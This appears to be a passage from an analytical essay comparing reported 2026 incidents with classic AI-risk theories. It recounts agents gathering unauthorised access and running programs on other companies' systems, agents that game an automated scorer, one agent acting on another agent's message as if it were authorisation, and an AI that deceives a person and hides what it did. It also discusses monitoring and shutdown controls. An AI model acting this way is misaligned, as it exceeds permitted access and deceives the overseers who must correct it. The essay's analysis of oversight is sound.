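The most important change is in the evidence on whether systems will actually do what would be useful to them, which David Thorstad and other critics had doubted. In July, some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access and information that might be useful to the group. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classes this as unauthorised acquisition of resources, one of its indicators of loss of control. The incident supports instrumental convergence, but it happened in a hacking test, which rewards gaining access to computers,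 so it is weaker evidence about an agent that books travel or writes reports.

Other behaviour fits Nick Bostrom's list less well. He expected agents to try to stay in existence, but some of OpenAI's agents deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer worked. This is consistent with his theory, because it treats survival only as a means to an end, and the means can change with the situation. He also expected agents to guard their goals, but these agents adopted goals from one another rather easily.

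One agent wrote that running unauthorised programs on Hugging Face's systems would be wrong, and paused. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation. Russell's robot would also have paused, but his design depends on a person who knows whether the action is good and tells the robot. The test was automated, with hundreds of agents, and no person was there to ask. OpenAI has since said it is training its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task looks impossible, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources.

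Greenblatt reported that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were trying to deceive a program that assigned scores. The AISI case is more troubling because the agent deceived a person and hid what it had done when challenged, as the trading bot had done in a simulation in 2023. Neither case amounts to Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a machine behaves perfectly during testing and waits to act. These agents misbehaved during the test and wrote down what they were doing in text that people could read, so staff who monitored that text would have had a good chance of catching them. This is encouraging about these models, though Bostrom would answer that a machine that was successfully waiting would not appear in an incident report.

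Nobody has reported a lasting escape in either incident. The agents ran programs on other companies' computers, but OpenAI still held the research model itself, which it deactivated and encrypted. Neither incident came close to what Kinniment and colleagues were trying to anticipate, a system that keeps itself running after its developer has tried to stop it.

The agents also did not come near a strategic advantage. Hundreds of them together broke into one company, whose staff stopped them, and they sometimes got in one another's way. But their large numbers could partly make up for falling short of superintelligence, as could the weeks they had in which no one with the authority to stop them understood what they were doing.

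### What the incidents say about slow handover

Neither incident shows people gradually handing over decisions until they can't take them back. OpenAI halted its largest training run at considerable cost, which is evidence that a leading company could still reverse course in 2026, at least for a few months and under public pressure.

The way people supervised the agents is more relevant. OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs in May and June and let the work continue. AISI's staff kept an arrangement that had been safe with weaker models. At both organizations, people had the authority to intervene but used it late, partly because nothing had gone badly wrong before. This resembles the early part of Christiano's story, in which people fix small failures and keep relying on the systems.

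The agents were too fast and too numerous for people to follow, so OpenAI is relying more on AI to watch them. Under its new rules, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company eventually aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" in severe cases. Automatic shutdown is probably safer than waiting for a person to read thousands of messages, and a system that can only switch things off can do only limited harm. But it would also shift part of the decision about when to stop an AI system from people to other AI systems.
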